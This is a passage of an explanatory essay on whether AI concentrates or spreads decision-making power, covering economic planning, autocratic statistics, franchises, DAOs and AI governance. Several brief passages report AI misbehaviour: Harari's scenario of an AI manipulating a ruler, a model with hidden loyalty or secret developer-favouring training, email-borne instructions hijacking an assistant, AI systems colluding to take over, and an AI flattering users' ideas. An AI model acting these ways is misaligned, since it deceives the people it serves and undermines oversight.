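Computers have improved since then, but Shalizi's one second already allowed for about a decade of progress. Starting from three minutes, a desktop of 2012 would have needed about 180,000 years for the plan with 1,000 locations. If speeds had doubled every 17 months, the rate behind his forecasts, a desktop in 2026 would still need about 200 years. A government could buy a thousand desktops, which would finish in about ten weeks if they could share the work perfectly. They could not, because the parts of the plan depend on one another, but the plan with 1,000 locations no longer looks hopeless. Planning for a million versions of each product would take 30 billion times as long.

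Accepting a less exact plan does not help much. By the formula, accepting an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a million cuts the computing time by only two thirds. Calculating only the right prices and leaving people to trade at them, as some characters in *Red Plenty* propose, does not help either. As far as anyone knew when Shalizi wrote, calculating those prices was as hard as calculating the whole plan.

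If the problem were split so that each of the 1,000 locations had its own plan for 12 million products, and each plan took a second, one computer could finish them all in 17 minutes instead of a thousand years. But each plan would be made without regard to the others, so Moscow and Smolensk might both plan to use the same cotton. They would then need some way to settle their claims, such as trading. Shalizi observes that each planner would be very much like a firm, with a scope that depended on how much information it could process. As computers improved, each could take on more. This is close to what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict when a headquarters gains processing capacity.

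Fixed costs make the planner's problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a pilot and a runway whether it carries three passengers or 300, and the planner cannot order half a flight. Linear programming assumes that such fractions are possible, and no general method is known to find the best plan efficiently without that assumption. Airlines still schedule their fleets by computer every day, using methods that usually find a good plan but do not guarantee the best one.

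The most persuasive reply to the argument from computation is that a planner needs only to do better than the existing economy. The formula gives the time needed to guarantee a plan close to the best possible one, and markets offer no such guarantee. Shalizi accepts that planning works within limited domains if planners get good data, and that these domains will expand as computers improve.

### What the plan is for

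Linear programming needs a value for every product before it can begin, so the planner must know, for example, how many towels are worth one nappy. A faster computer would not provide these values. Kantorovich avoided the need for them by maximising the output of goods in fixed proportions, such as three nappies to every towel, but someone still has to choose the proportions.

Shalizi thinks planning is feasible inside firms because a firm can judge its plans by profit. Profit cannot guide a plan for a whole economy, because a planner who sets all the prices can make any activity look profitable. People also disagree about what they want. Suppose three citizens vote on three plans. From best to worst, one ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan they adopt, a majority prefers another.

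If voters instead chose between short summaries, such as more housing or more hospitals, officials would have to fill in the details. Those details also involve value judgments, such as which town gets the hospital. A dictator would not need to consult anyone, but he would have no opinion on most of 12 billion quantities, so his officials would have to guess or bargain among themselves.

AI could do some of this work by learning what each person likes and predicting how they would choose. It could probably fill in the details of a plan better than a tired official could. But if a million people want a quiet park and 10,000 badly want a motorway through it, accurate predictions of their preferences don't settle whose should count for more. In a market, the preferences of people with more money count for more. Shalizi dislikes this because it puts the whims of the rich above the needs of the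 poor, and he favours combining markets with a more equal distribution of income. Every system therefore has to deal with the lack of an agreed goal. Markets settle the question less visibly, through millions of small purchases, whereas a planner has to settle it openly or pretend that it is a technical matter.

### The dictator's dilemma

The arguments so far would apply even to a planner whom everyone trusted. A feared ruler also faces the dictator's dilemma. The more he punishes bad news, the less he can learn about his own position. If he stops punishing it, he learns more, but so do his opponents, who may discover how many others share their views.

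Suppose 20 of a country's 100 provinces have a bad harvest, and 18 of those 20 governors are too frightened to admit it. The ruler receives 98 good reports, and 18 of them are false. If he knew only that a fifth of harvests fail, he would put the chance of failure in any province at 20 per cent. After a good report, he should still put it at 18 per cent, so he has learned almost nothing from the report. More reports of the same kind would not help, and an AI system trained to predict the reports would learn a failure rate of 2 per cent.

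*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes political systems as feedback systems, in which a government tries something and then finds out whether it worked. Democracies get feedback, often poor, from votes, protests and newspapers. Autocracies suppress much of this feedback, so their rulers are tempted to use machine learning to find out what people think. But the ruler's ideology shapes what the models look for and how officials interpret the results, and the data may simply reflect his prejudices.

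The error can also sustain itself. Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but the police believe one is more disloyal and send 60 per cent of their patrols there. If every patrol makes the same number of arrests, 60 per cent of the arrests will be in that district. A system trained on those arrests will then recommend sending 60 per cent of the patrols there, and the police will take this as confirmation of their belief.

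The same thing has happened in democracies, but Farrell and colleagues think people there can see some of these biases and complain about them with a chance of success. In an autocracy, officials hold the same assumptions that are built into the algorithms, and those who could correct them have good reason to keep quiet.

A clever ruler can ease the dilemma by leaving some complaints alone. The essay mentions a suggestion from 2013 that China was slow to remove online grievances because the leadership learned something useful from them. The essay relies mostly on examples and predates the wide use of language models. There is better evidence that fear distorts what governments report, although it concerns earlier methods of gathering information.

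### Growth figures and night lights

In 1937 a Soviet census counted about 162 million people, several million fewer than Stalin expected. The authorities executed the officials in charge, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's account of research on false statistics. The next census, in 1939, reported 170 million.

Outsiders usually can't easily tell how much a government exaggerates economic growth, because they have only its own figures. Satellites provide a second source by recording how brightly a country shines at night, which tends to increase as people build, travel and trade more. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, by Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, shows how to combine the two sources. Where official accounts are poor, the best estimate gives the official figures and the lights roughly equal weight, so if a government reports growth of 6 per cent and the lights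 suggest 4, the estimate is about 5.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared how much growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, governments report for a given increase in night-time light. If all governments were equally honest, and their economies otherwise similar, the amount should not depend on how free the country is. He found that more authoritarian governments report more growth for the same increase in light, and he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, a government would report true growth of 3 per cent as about 4 per cent. After 20 years, it would claim that the economy had grown by 121 per cent when it had really grown by 81 per cent.

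Martinez took account of many differences between countries, in case the gap had an innocent cause such as industries that produce a lot without much light. An earlier draft reported that economic structure, electrification, the growth of cities and the quality of statistical offices could not explain the gap. It was also wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had lost its eligibility for foreign aid and no longer gained by looking poor. Governments had more reason to exaggerate at those times, and it is difficult to see why the relation between light and output would change then unless someone was adjusting the figures.

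The study is good evidence that autocracies publish inflated figures, but their rulers may know that the figures are inflated. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told an American ambassador in 2007 that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. He knew his subordinates exaggerated and had found measures they were less likely to falsify.

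### Grain quotas and famine

China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 shows what can happen when a central government acts on wrong figures. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the countryside. An earlier version of the paper puts the 1959 harvest at 13 per cent below the previous year's, but still almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. A national food shortage therefore cannot explain why so many people starved.

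The researchers found that rural regions producing more food per person had higher death rates, the opposite of the pattern in normal years. They attribute the reversal to how the government took grain from the countryside. It based each region's quota on the expected harvest, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quotas when the actual harvest was different.

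An invented example shows how this could starve the best farmers. Each person needs 90 units of grain. Planners expect a harvest of 200 units per person in the rich region and 120 in the poor one, and they set quotas to collect 90 and 12. That would leave the rich region with 110 units per person and the poor one with 108, which looks fair. If both harvests then fall by 13 per cent and the quotas stay the same, the rich region keeps 84 units per person and the poor one about 92. People in the rich region go hungry although they grew nearly twice what they needed.

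This supports Hayek's point about delay at least as much as the argument about lying, because a quota fixed in advance could have caused the same pattern even if every official had been honest. But officials also hid the truth. Farrell and colleagues say the disaster went unnoticed partly because provincial leaders were unwilling to report accurate statistics. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people who held similar views, which gave other officials a reason to go on reporting good harvests.

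A ruler may also have the facts and not care. The economist Acemoglu (2023) disputes the hope that AI could make central planning work, citing the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his view, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, so the famine did not result from a failure to calculate the right allocation. China also kept exporting grain during its famine. Better data might have saved many people in China if the leaders had been willing to use it, but on Acemoglu's account it would have saved nobody in Ukraine and might have helped Stalin find more grain.

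### What machines can see without being told

One reply to the dictator's dilemma is that sensors and payment records do not depend on officials daring to report bad news. A government that could watch fields from orbit would have seen that the harvest of 1959 was poor, whatever provincial officials reported. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that outsiders could check official statistics against satellite data on night lights, which is harder to manipulate than accounts. A ruler could check his own governors' reports in the same way, so AI that reads such data might reduce some of the ignorance that ruined earlier planners. This is probably the best argument against expecting central control to fail as it did before.

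Measurement works best for things that are visible and nobody has yet learned to fake. Once a ruler starts promoting officials based on a measurement, the officials have a reason to interfere with it. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality monitors to get cleaner readings. Farrell and colleagues report that in China's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi Jinping had presented as a success for big data and AI, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. The numbers were accurate in the sense that those people no longer lived in poor villages, but many then fell back into poverty.

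Officials can also ignore a system that works. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online network for reporting diseases, which should have made it easy to alert Beijing. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities punished a doctor who warned of it and, until important political meetings were over, kept announcing that there were no new cases. A ruler could bypass the officials by having hospital computers report automatically, but doctors would still decide what to enter.

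Sensors are least useful for learning what people think, so a ruler can know almost everything his people do and still be surprised by a revolt. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, a Spotmedia interview about *Nexus*, Harari says that Iran uses facial recognition to identify women who drive without a hijab and to confiscate their cars. This requires no informers, but the cameras cannot detect women who wear a hijab only because they are being watched. Stricter enforcement would make the law look more popular, because more women would comply. Purchases and private messages may reveal what some of these women think, until they learn to be careful there too.

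### One adviser to corrupt

Harari describes another danger, which remains even if the AI's information is good. In the same interview, he points out that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but all of them had to fear that their subordinates would overthrow them or turn them into puppets. A ruler who hands too much power to AI could become its puppet instead. In an authoritarian state, the AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". In the United States, an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies.

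The Roman emperor Tiberius came close to this fate with a human adviser. He withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control most of what reached him from Rome. Sejanus used this to destroy his own rivals. Tiberius survived because he had a second source of information. According to the historian Josephus, his sister-in-law Antonia warned him in a letter carried by a trusted slave, and he had Sejanus executed.

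An AI system with a hidden loyalty to a company or a foreign spy agency could steer a ruler in the same way. If it had an even chance of deceiving a dictator, and the same chance with each of five institutions that judged independently, it would deceive all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

Democracies do not always have that protection. A president who can order a military strike alone is as exposed as a dictator when making that decision. Congress, the courts and the newspapers would add little protection if they all consulted the president's AI system.

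A careful dictator could try to get independent information by running several AI systems from different makers and comparing their answers, much as some rulers have kept rival secret police forces. That would make him harder to fool if the systems did not share faults. But they would sometimes disagree, and he would have to decide which to believe. To do that well, he would need people who could investigate for themselves and were not afraid to tell him what they found.

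## The case that AI spreads capability outwards

Most of the arguments so far are about what a headquarters or a ruler could do with AI, but managers and citizens can use it too. Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from this point in his reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He accepts that AI could centralise power in organisations but thinks it could also do the opposite. AI could carry know-how outwards from headquarters, one person with AI may be able to do the work of a department, and the technology may spread quickly.

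### What a restaurant owner could take back

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, local managers hold the knowledge that is hard to write down. Goldfarb points out that in a franchise, head office often holds it instead. Head office knows how to market the food and run the supply chain, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions as standard procedures. AI may therefore have more left to codify at head office than in the restaurant.

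He imagines a local restaurant owner using AI to forecast demand, manage stock and analyse her customers, work that used to take the resources of a large company. The table covers his example and some further decisions.

| Decision | What the franchise provides | What the owner could do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| How much food to order | Forecasts based on many branches | Forecast from her own sales, the weather and local events |
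| How many staff to call in | A standard rota | Plan each shift from the same forecast |
| Menu and prices | Results of trials in other branches | Find out which dishes bring her customers back |
| Local advertising | A marketing department | Write and test her own advertisements |
| Terms with suppliers | A bulk discount | Compare offers, but still buy for one restaurant |
| The name over the door | Customers who already know it | Very little |

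With AI she could take over ordering, staffing, menus and local advertising, if her contract allowed it. AI helps much less with the discount and the name, because these come from the chain's size and not from anything head office knows.

Suppose she sells £1 million of food a year and keeps 40p of each pound after the costs that rise with sales. She pays the franchise £100,000 in fees, which leaves £300,000 for rent and her own income. If she left, she would lose the bulk discount and might keep only 37p of each pound. Without AI, she might also have to spend £60,000 on people to do the forecasting and marketing, and she would be worse off if her sales fell by 3 per cent. If software did the same work for £10,000, her sales could fall by up to 16 per cent before she was worse off.

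A famous name may well be worth more than 16 per cent of sales. But an owner who could afford to leave can benefit without leaving, by bargaining for lower fees or more freedom. Head office would also have AI, along with the records of every branch. It could probably still predict better than she could how a new dish would sell, but its advantage would be smaller for dishes she had served for years.

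### One person with AI and two without

Goldfarb cites a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, as evidence that one person can do what used to take several. He used a 2025 working paper, and *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) gives the published results.

Between May and July 2024, the researchers ran one-day online workshops in which 791 of the company's professionals worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how anyone had worked.

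| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality gain over one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two without it. The gains were modest, roughly 10 per cent for people with AI and 6 per cent for pairs without it. The AI also gave staff access to expertise from other departments. Without it, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it the two groups' proposals were much alike.

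People with AI were worse, however, at choosing between ideas. Everyone began with five and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and people with AI only about 37 per cent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have responded too favourably to what people showed it. People with AI had better ideas to begin with, so the ones they chose were still better on average.

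The teams had only two people and worked for a day, so the experiment doesn't show how AI would affect a whole department. The task also covered only the first stage of developing a product, and people with AI had an hour's training in using it. On the other hand, GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the gain is out of date. The bigger difficulty for Goldfarb's argument is that everyone in the experiment worked for Procter & Gamble, whose leaders would still decide what to do with the proposals. The experiment shows that expertise can spread through a firm without changing who makes the decisions. A company with these results could give small teams more freedom, or it could employ fewer people.

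Goldfarb also mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to make possible a one-person company worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation. Which it is depends partly on how many such companies there are. A thousand of them competing with one large firm would spread decisions out, although each would put a lot of money in one person's hands.

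Goldfarb's remaining argument is that AI has spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and by late 2024 about 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. These user counts don't show whether the restaurant owner has anything as good as what head office has. He accepts that wide access depends on competition between several models and on rules that permit open ones.

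### Buterin's programme

In *d/acc*, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes a way to spread technology without making the world more dangerous. The name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up inventions that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers, and to choose ones that do not need a powerful authority to run them.

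He thinks defence and decentralisation depend on each other. Small communities can survive without a protector where defence is easy, but where attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest rules or accept a protector who then stays in charge. He rejects centralised defence because the centre may itself cause the harm. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

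He illustrates the programme with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket devices that detect the virus in the air, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical centre can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months.

As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air reduces this to 1.8. If 60 per cent of people take the precautions and so infect 80 per cent fewer others, the average falls to about 0.94 and the outbreak dies out. Without cleaner air, the same precautions would reduce the average only to about 1.56, and the outbreak would keep growing. No government has to force anyone, but somebody has to have invented and sold the devices in time. The programme has attracted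 some money and effort. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin's earlier essay on the subject inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch its own programme.

Buterin wants AI tools that respond to their users and run on their users' machines. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026), he describes how he tries to do this himself. He runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on a laptop, and it can open only the folders he allows. His assistant can read his email and send messages to him, but he has to confirm any message to someone else. He recommends the same rule for payments, perhaps with a daily allowance of $100. He is mainly worried that a stranger's email could contain instructions that make the assistant act against his interests.

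He hopes that a person and a model will make different mistakes, so that each can catch the other's. But a model trained on human writing may fall for some of the same tricks as people, so their errors are probably not fully independent.

Buterin warns that even a model running on a user's own laptop may have been secretly trained to favour its developer. Publishing the parameters does not reveal how the developer trained them.

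He also admits that local models are too weak for many of the tasks he cares about most. His local model wrote a working flashcard program and a game of Snake at the first attempt, but it could not write some harder cryptographic code. He eventually gave that task to Anthropic's Claude, which got it right first time. For such tasks he would keep using remote models, but would hide who was asking and have the local model remove private details first.

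### Tools that still answer to their supplier

Goldfarb cites Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, as examples of coordination without central control. The two companies supply logistics, payments and analysis, while millions of small sellers make their own business decisions. However, a restaurant owner who leaves a franchise and sells her sauces through Amazon has moved from one hub to another.

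But the owner of a marketplace can change its terms. Suppose a seller makes £400,000 a year in sales through one and keeps a tenth, or £40,000, as profit. If the owner raises the fee by three percentage points, her profit falls by £12,000 to £28,000. At her old margin, she would earn more by leaving only if she kept more than 70 per cent of her sales elsewhere. The owner can therefore take much of what she gains from the marketplace's tools, even though she still decides what to sell and at what price.

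An AI supplier can also cut its customers off. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave an example in the council's interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, recorded in June 2026. He said the American government had objected to foreigners using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and that Anthropic had responded by withdrawing it from everyone. A European chemical company that relied on American AI could lose access to it because of a decision in Washington.

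Goldfarb answers that competition limits what any one supplier can demand. This argument is stronger for AI models than for marketplaces, because a seller who leaves a marketplace loses access to its shoppers, while a different model can often do the same job. Buterin found that he could generally connect software designed for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to the model on his laptop. Nobody can withdraw that model from him. But he says it is not good enough for the hardest work, so people will depend most on suppliers for the work where AI is most valuable to them.

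### When the members own the platform

Sellers could own a marketplace together instead of using one that someone else owns. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) attempt something like this. Their rules run as programs on a blockchain, and members vote on changes, usually with one vote for each token they hold.

They can work well for a single clear purpose. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes one that raised over $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the American constitution. It lost the auction, and the program refunded the contributors.

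Where DAOs have to keep making decisions, a few members usually end up making them. Balietti and colleagues cite a study of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, in which voters who held more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Average participation was about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary corporations. Kitzler and colleagues examined 872 DAOs and found that in 7.54 per cent of them, the founders, developers and other insiders typically had enough votes to decide matters alone.

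This didn't require anyone to break the rules. Founders and early investors often receive many tokens, anyone with money can buy more, and most members don't vote. In Uniswap and Compound, two large financial DAOs, members use less than a tenth of the tokens in an average vote. If exactly a tenth are used, a member with slightly more than a twentieth of all the tokens can outvote everybody else. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy gathered enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal that moved part of Compound's reserves into a vault under the trader's control.

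DAOs give richer members more votes by design, so they are a poor guide to systems where each person has one vote. The evidence on turnout applies more widely, because a right to take part spreads power only if people use it, and using it takes time.

AI might help with that. An agent could read every proposal and vote as its owner would wish. But Balietti and colleagues warn that such agents might miss changes in the wider world and stop acting in their owners' interests. And if most members used the same company's agent, that company would become the hub.

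### Who should have dangerous capabilities

Goldfarb himself notes that spreading AI also spreads the means of attack, including cyberattacks, misinformation and advanced weapons. This is the main reason some people concerned with AI safety would prefer a few supervised developers. In an early version of the idea, Mallaby recounts, a single laboratory would develop AI for all humanity. With no competitors, it could work slowly and test each system two or three times before releasing it.

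Those who hold this view can accept that nearly everyone would use AI well, because a single person who does not could cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 0.5 per cent. If 100,000 people have the same capability, and each is a hundred times less likely than a developer to cause a catastrophe, the chance is about 63 per cent. The figures are invented, and an attacker may also need materials or skills that no model provides. But a low risk per user can still add up to a high overall risk when there are many users.

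Attacks that use open-weight models are also harder to stop. Mallaby describes hackers in Mexico who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to steal data until the companies cut them off. Nobody could have cut them off if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers. He therefore wants a public authority to test powerful models before release, as regulators test medicines, and he wants the United States and China to agree on limits on publishing them. He thinks governments could enforce such rules because training a leading model takes a huge, visible cluster of chips.

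However, he does not want a single country to control AI. He points out that atomic bombs were used in war only while one country had them. He would also let other countries have their own switch for turning off the AI they use, provided they had a responsible safety institute to operate it. This would protect the European chemical company from the US government, but not citizens from their own governments.

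Buterin calls the safety community's criticism the most compelling he received. These critics argued that defensive inventions would be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) considers such a scenario, in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and brings either utopia or annihilation by 2030. This would be a problem for his programme because AI would design most of the defences, and the best systems could design them badly if they cooperated in trying to take over.

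In reply to the demand for regulation, he argues that armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that governments would exempt them from safety rules. For everyone else, he favours legal liability for harm. He would hold users liable, and also the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, since many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do serious damage. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security, whoever had built the AI.

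If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to slow AI down worldwide. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a chip that let it run only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding their signatures.

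Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop most of the world's AI, which would make them a very powerful hub. But the signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the bodies could not shut down one company or country and spare another. They would also have no say in how people used AI while it was running. The plan's weak point, which Buterin found in other regulation, is that it would not stop a military whose government had exempted its machines.

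## Whether computers and AI have moved decisions to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move decisions towards head offices, while Goldfarb thinks it could move them outwards. Companies used computers to run their branches long before they had modern AI, and two governments tried to build computer networks for their whole economies. That history provides a partial test of both forecasts, although most of it concerns much simpler machines.

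### Cookies and groceries

In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with software from head office. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the software forecast the number of customers and then set a plan for each shop: when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

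Mrs. Fields is one of the clearest cases of computers taking decisions away from local managers, but the company may not have gained by it. It lost money in 1988 and closed dozens of shops, though it had also expanded very fast, so the software may not have been to blame.

Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 a private satellite network linked its stores to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see how each product was selling in each store. In 1991 the company added Retail Link, a system that worked out what every store needed to reorder. Managers in Bentonville chose which items a store would stock, and how many. Retail Link also gave suppliers live sales data, but it did not give store managers more decisions to make.

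Independent shopkeepers had no head office to take over their decisions, but they could lose customers to chains. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of Independence, Iowa. In 1985, its first full year there, Walmart sold $10 million of goods, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million, so other shops must have lost nearly $8 million in sales. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years.

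### Bigger firms and who decides inside them

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures for whole industries. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see these figures as part of "clear evidence" that decisions are moving to the centre in much of the economy.

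That is too strong, because market share measures a company's share of sales, not who makes its decisions. Suppose one company buys 100 hardware shops and lets each manager keep choosing the stock and prices. Its market share rises, but hardly any decisions move to head office. If it later takes those choices away from the managers, many decisions move to head office, but its market share may stay the same.

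When a chain run like Walmart replaces independent shops, decisions about stock move to a head office. The retail figures therefore probably reflect some centralisation, but they don't measure how much, which depends on how many decisions the growing chains leave to their branch managers. National figures can also mislead about how much choice shoppers have. Smith and Ocampo, whom Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, found that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. If two chains open in a town that had one grocer, and the grocer closes, shoppers there have more stores to choose from even though the country has fewer retailers.

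The timing does not clearly show that computers were the cause either. According to Brynjolfsson and Benzell, small independent firms had 70 per cent of American retail sales in 1948. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the share of single shops at about half in 1977 and about a third in 2007. The two series may not match exactly, but the independents seem to have lost roughly 20 percentage points in the three decades before 1977 and 17 in the three decades after. Cars, motorways and bulk discounts presumably caused much of the early decline.

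Studies that compare firms or industries provide better evidence. They find that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales and less in staff, and that heavy spending on software predicts later gains in market share. But these findings are still about size, which is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Larger manufacturers, for example, tend to leave more decisions to their plant managers.

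### Knowing the answer and asking for it

That last result comes from *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014), which directly measured who makes decisions. The paper starts with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. A century ago, ambassadors could decide matters of war and peace because asking their governments took too long. They lost most of that power once they could ask quickly. Nurses gained power because they can now look up and diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

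In their theory, a hierarchy saves on learning because workers learn to deal with common problems and pass the rare ones to a manager. How much they learn depends on what learning costs compared with asking. In this invented example, a problem is worth learning if keeping up the skill costs less each month than the questions it saves.

| Change | Cost of knowing how to solve a problem (£ a month) | Cost of asking the manager (£ each time) | Worth learning if it comes up more than |
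|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 4 times a month |
| A database makes answers easy to find | 10 | 10 | once a month |
| Messaging makes questions easy to ask | 40 | 2.50 | 16 times a month |
| Both | 10 | 2.50 | 4 times a month |

A database helps workers settle more problems themselves, while messaging leads them to refer more problems to their managers. If looking up information and asking a manager become easier in the same proportion, the share of decisions that workers make themselves does not change.

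To test this, the researchers used a telephone survey of plant managers from the summer of 2006. The 2013 version of the paper, also by Bloom and colleagues, gives the details. They matched about 1,000 medium-sized manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries to a commercial database of the technology each firm used. The firms had an average of about 250 employees. Interviewers asked each manager how much he could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The managers did not know anyone was scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were doing.

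Enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that brings a firm's records of orders, stocks, machine failures, staff and money into one system, was one proxy for easier access to information. Design and manufacturing software for production workers was the other. Internal data networks, or intranets, were the proxy for easier communication.

Plant managers in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than those in otherwise similar firms, while those in firms with intranets had 0.19 less. If autonomy follows a bell curve, either difference would move a manager in the middle of a ranking of 100 by about eight places, and the two would roughly cancel out in a firm that had both. Production workers with design and manufacturing software also had more say over their own pace and tasks, and their managers supervised more people. Intranets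 seemed to reduce workers' autonomy too, but that result was not statistically significant.

These effects are modest. If the share of firms with ERP rose from 34 to 54 per cent, average autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues consider that substantial, because they estimate that the proportion of staff with degrees would have to rise by 38 per cent to have the same effect.

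Firms choose their own software, so those that already trusted their plant managers may have been more likely to buy ERP. The researchers tried to rule this out by using each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms further away were less likely to adopt ERP, and distance alone should not affect how much they trust their managers. ERP was still linked to more autonomy under this method. But the estimated effect for SAP's own software was 1.77 standard deviations, with a standard error of 1.03, which is implausibly large and very imprecise. The finding that ERP was linked to more autonomy and intranets to less is more convincing, because a firm that simply liked computers, or liked to delegate, would not easily produce both results.

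ERP software gave both headquarters and the plant manager easy access to a factory's records. On average, plant managers who had it decided more than those who didn't, which counts against the expectation that central databases lead to central decisions.

### Where generative AI fits

A language model can help a machine operator diagnose a fault that he would once have taken to an engineer. It can also condense a thousand branch reports into a page for the chief executive, and turn her reply into instructions for each branch. It lowers both of the costs in the table, so the theory makes no general prediction about which way decisions will move. A firm that gives the model to its operators will probably get a different result from one that gives it to head office.

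Technology can also move decisions in ways not shown in the table. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Baker and Hubbard on computers fitted in lorries, which let companies check how carefully their drivers drove. Companies responded by giving less work to independent drivers and more to employees. AI that monitors staff could have a similar effect even if it didn't make it easier for anyone to get questions answered. Software that takes over a worker's routine decisions leaves the worker with fewer to make, without giving the manager any more.

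*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that as AI becomes more effective and firms gather more data, decisions will keep moving to the centre and most jobs will have less autonomy, except those that involve managing the AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), also theoretical, argues that AI may give every worker expert knowledge, but that this will flatten a hierarchy only if managers let workers act on it. A warehouse worker gains no power from a recommendation on his screen if he still has to wait for his supervisor to approve it.

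*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that each supervisor will at first oversee more people, but that this increase will stop if some decisions still take a fixed amount of her time. Suppose she spends four hours a week on each of ten people, three on routine supervision and one on reviewing important decisions. If software did all the routine supervision, she could oversee 40 people in the same 40 hours, but no more unless the reviews took less time. Overseeing more people would not determine who makes the decisions, since she might leave more of them to each person, or the software might tell people what to do.

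None of these papers measures what happened to managers' authority after firms adopted AI. In September 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still listed such a test as future work. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* describes some of the data the test would need, including how often supervisors make decisions and how long they spend on reviews, in comparable workplaces before and after automation. Scores for how exposed an occupation is to AI would not be enough. A fair comparison is also hard because firms may give their best supervisors the most difficult work just as they introduce the new tools.

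### Two plans for a national network

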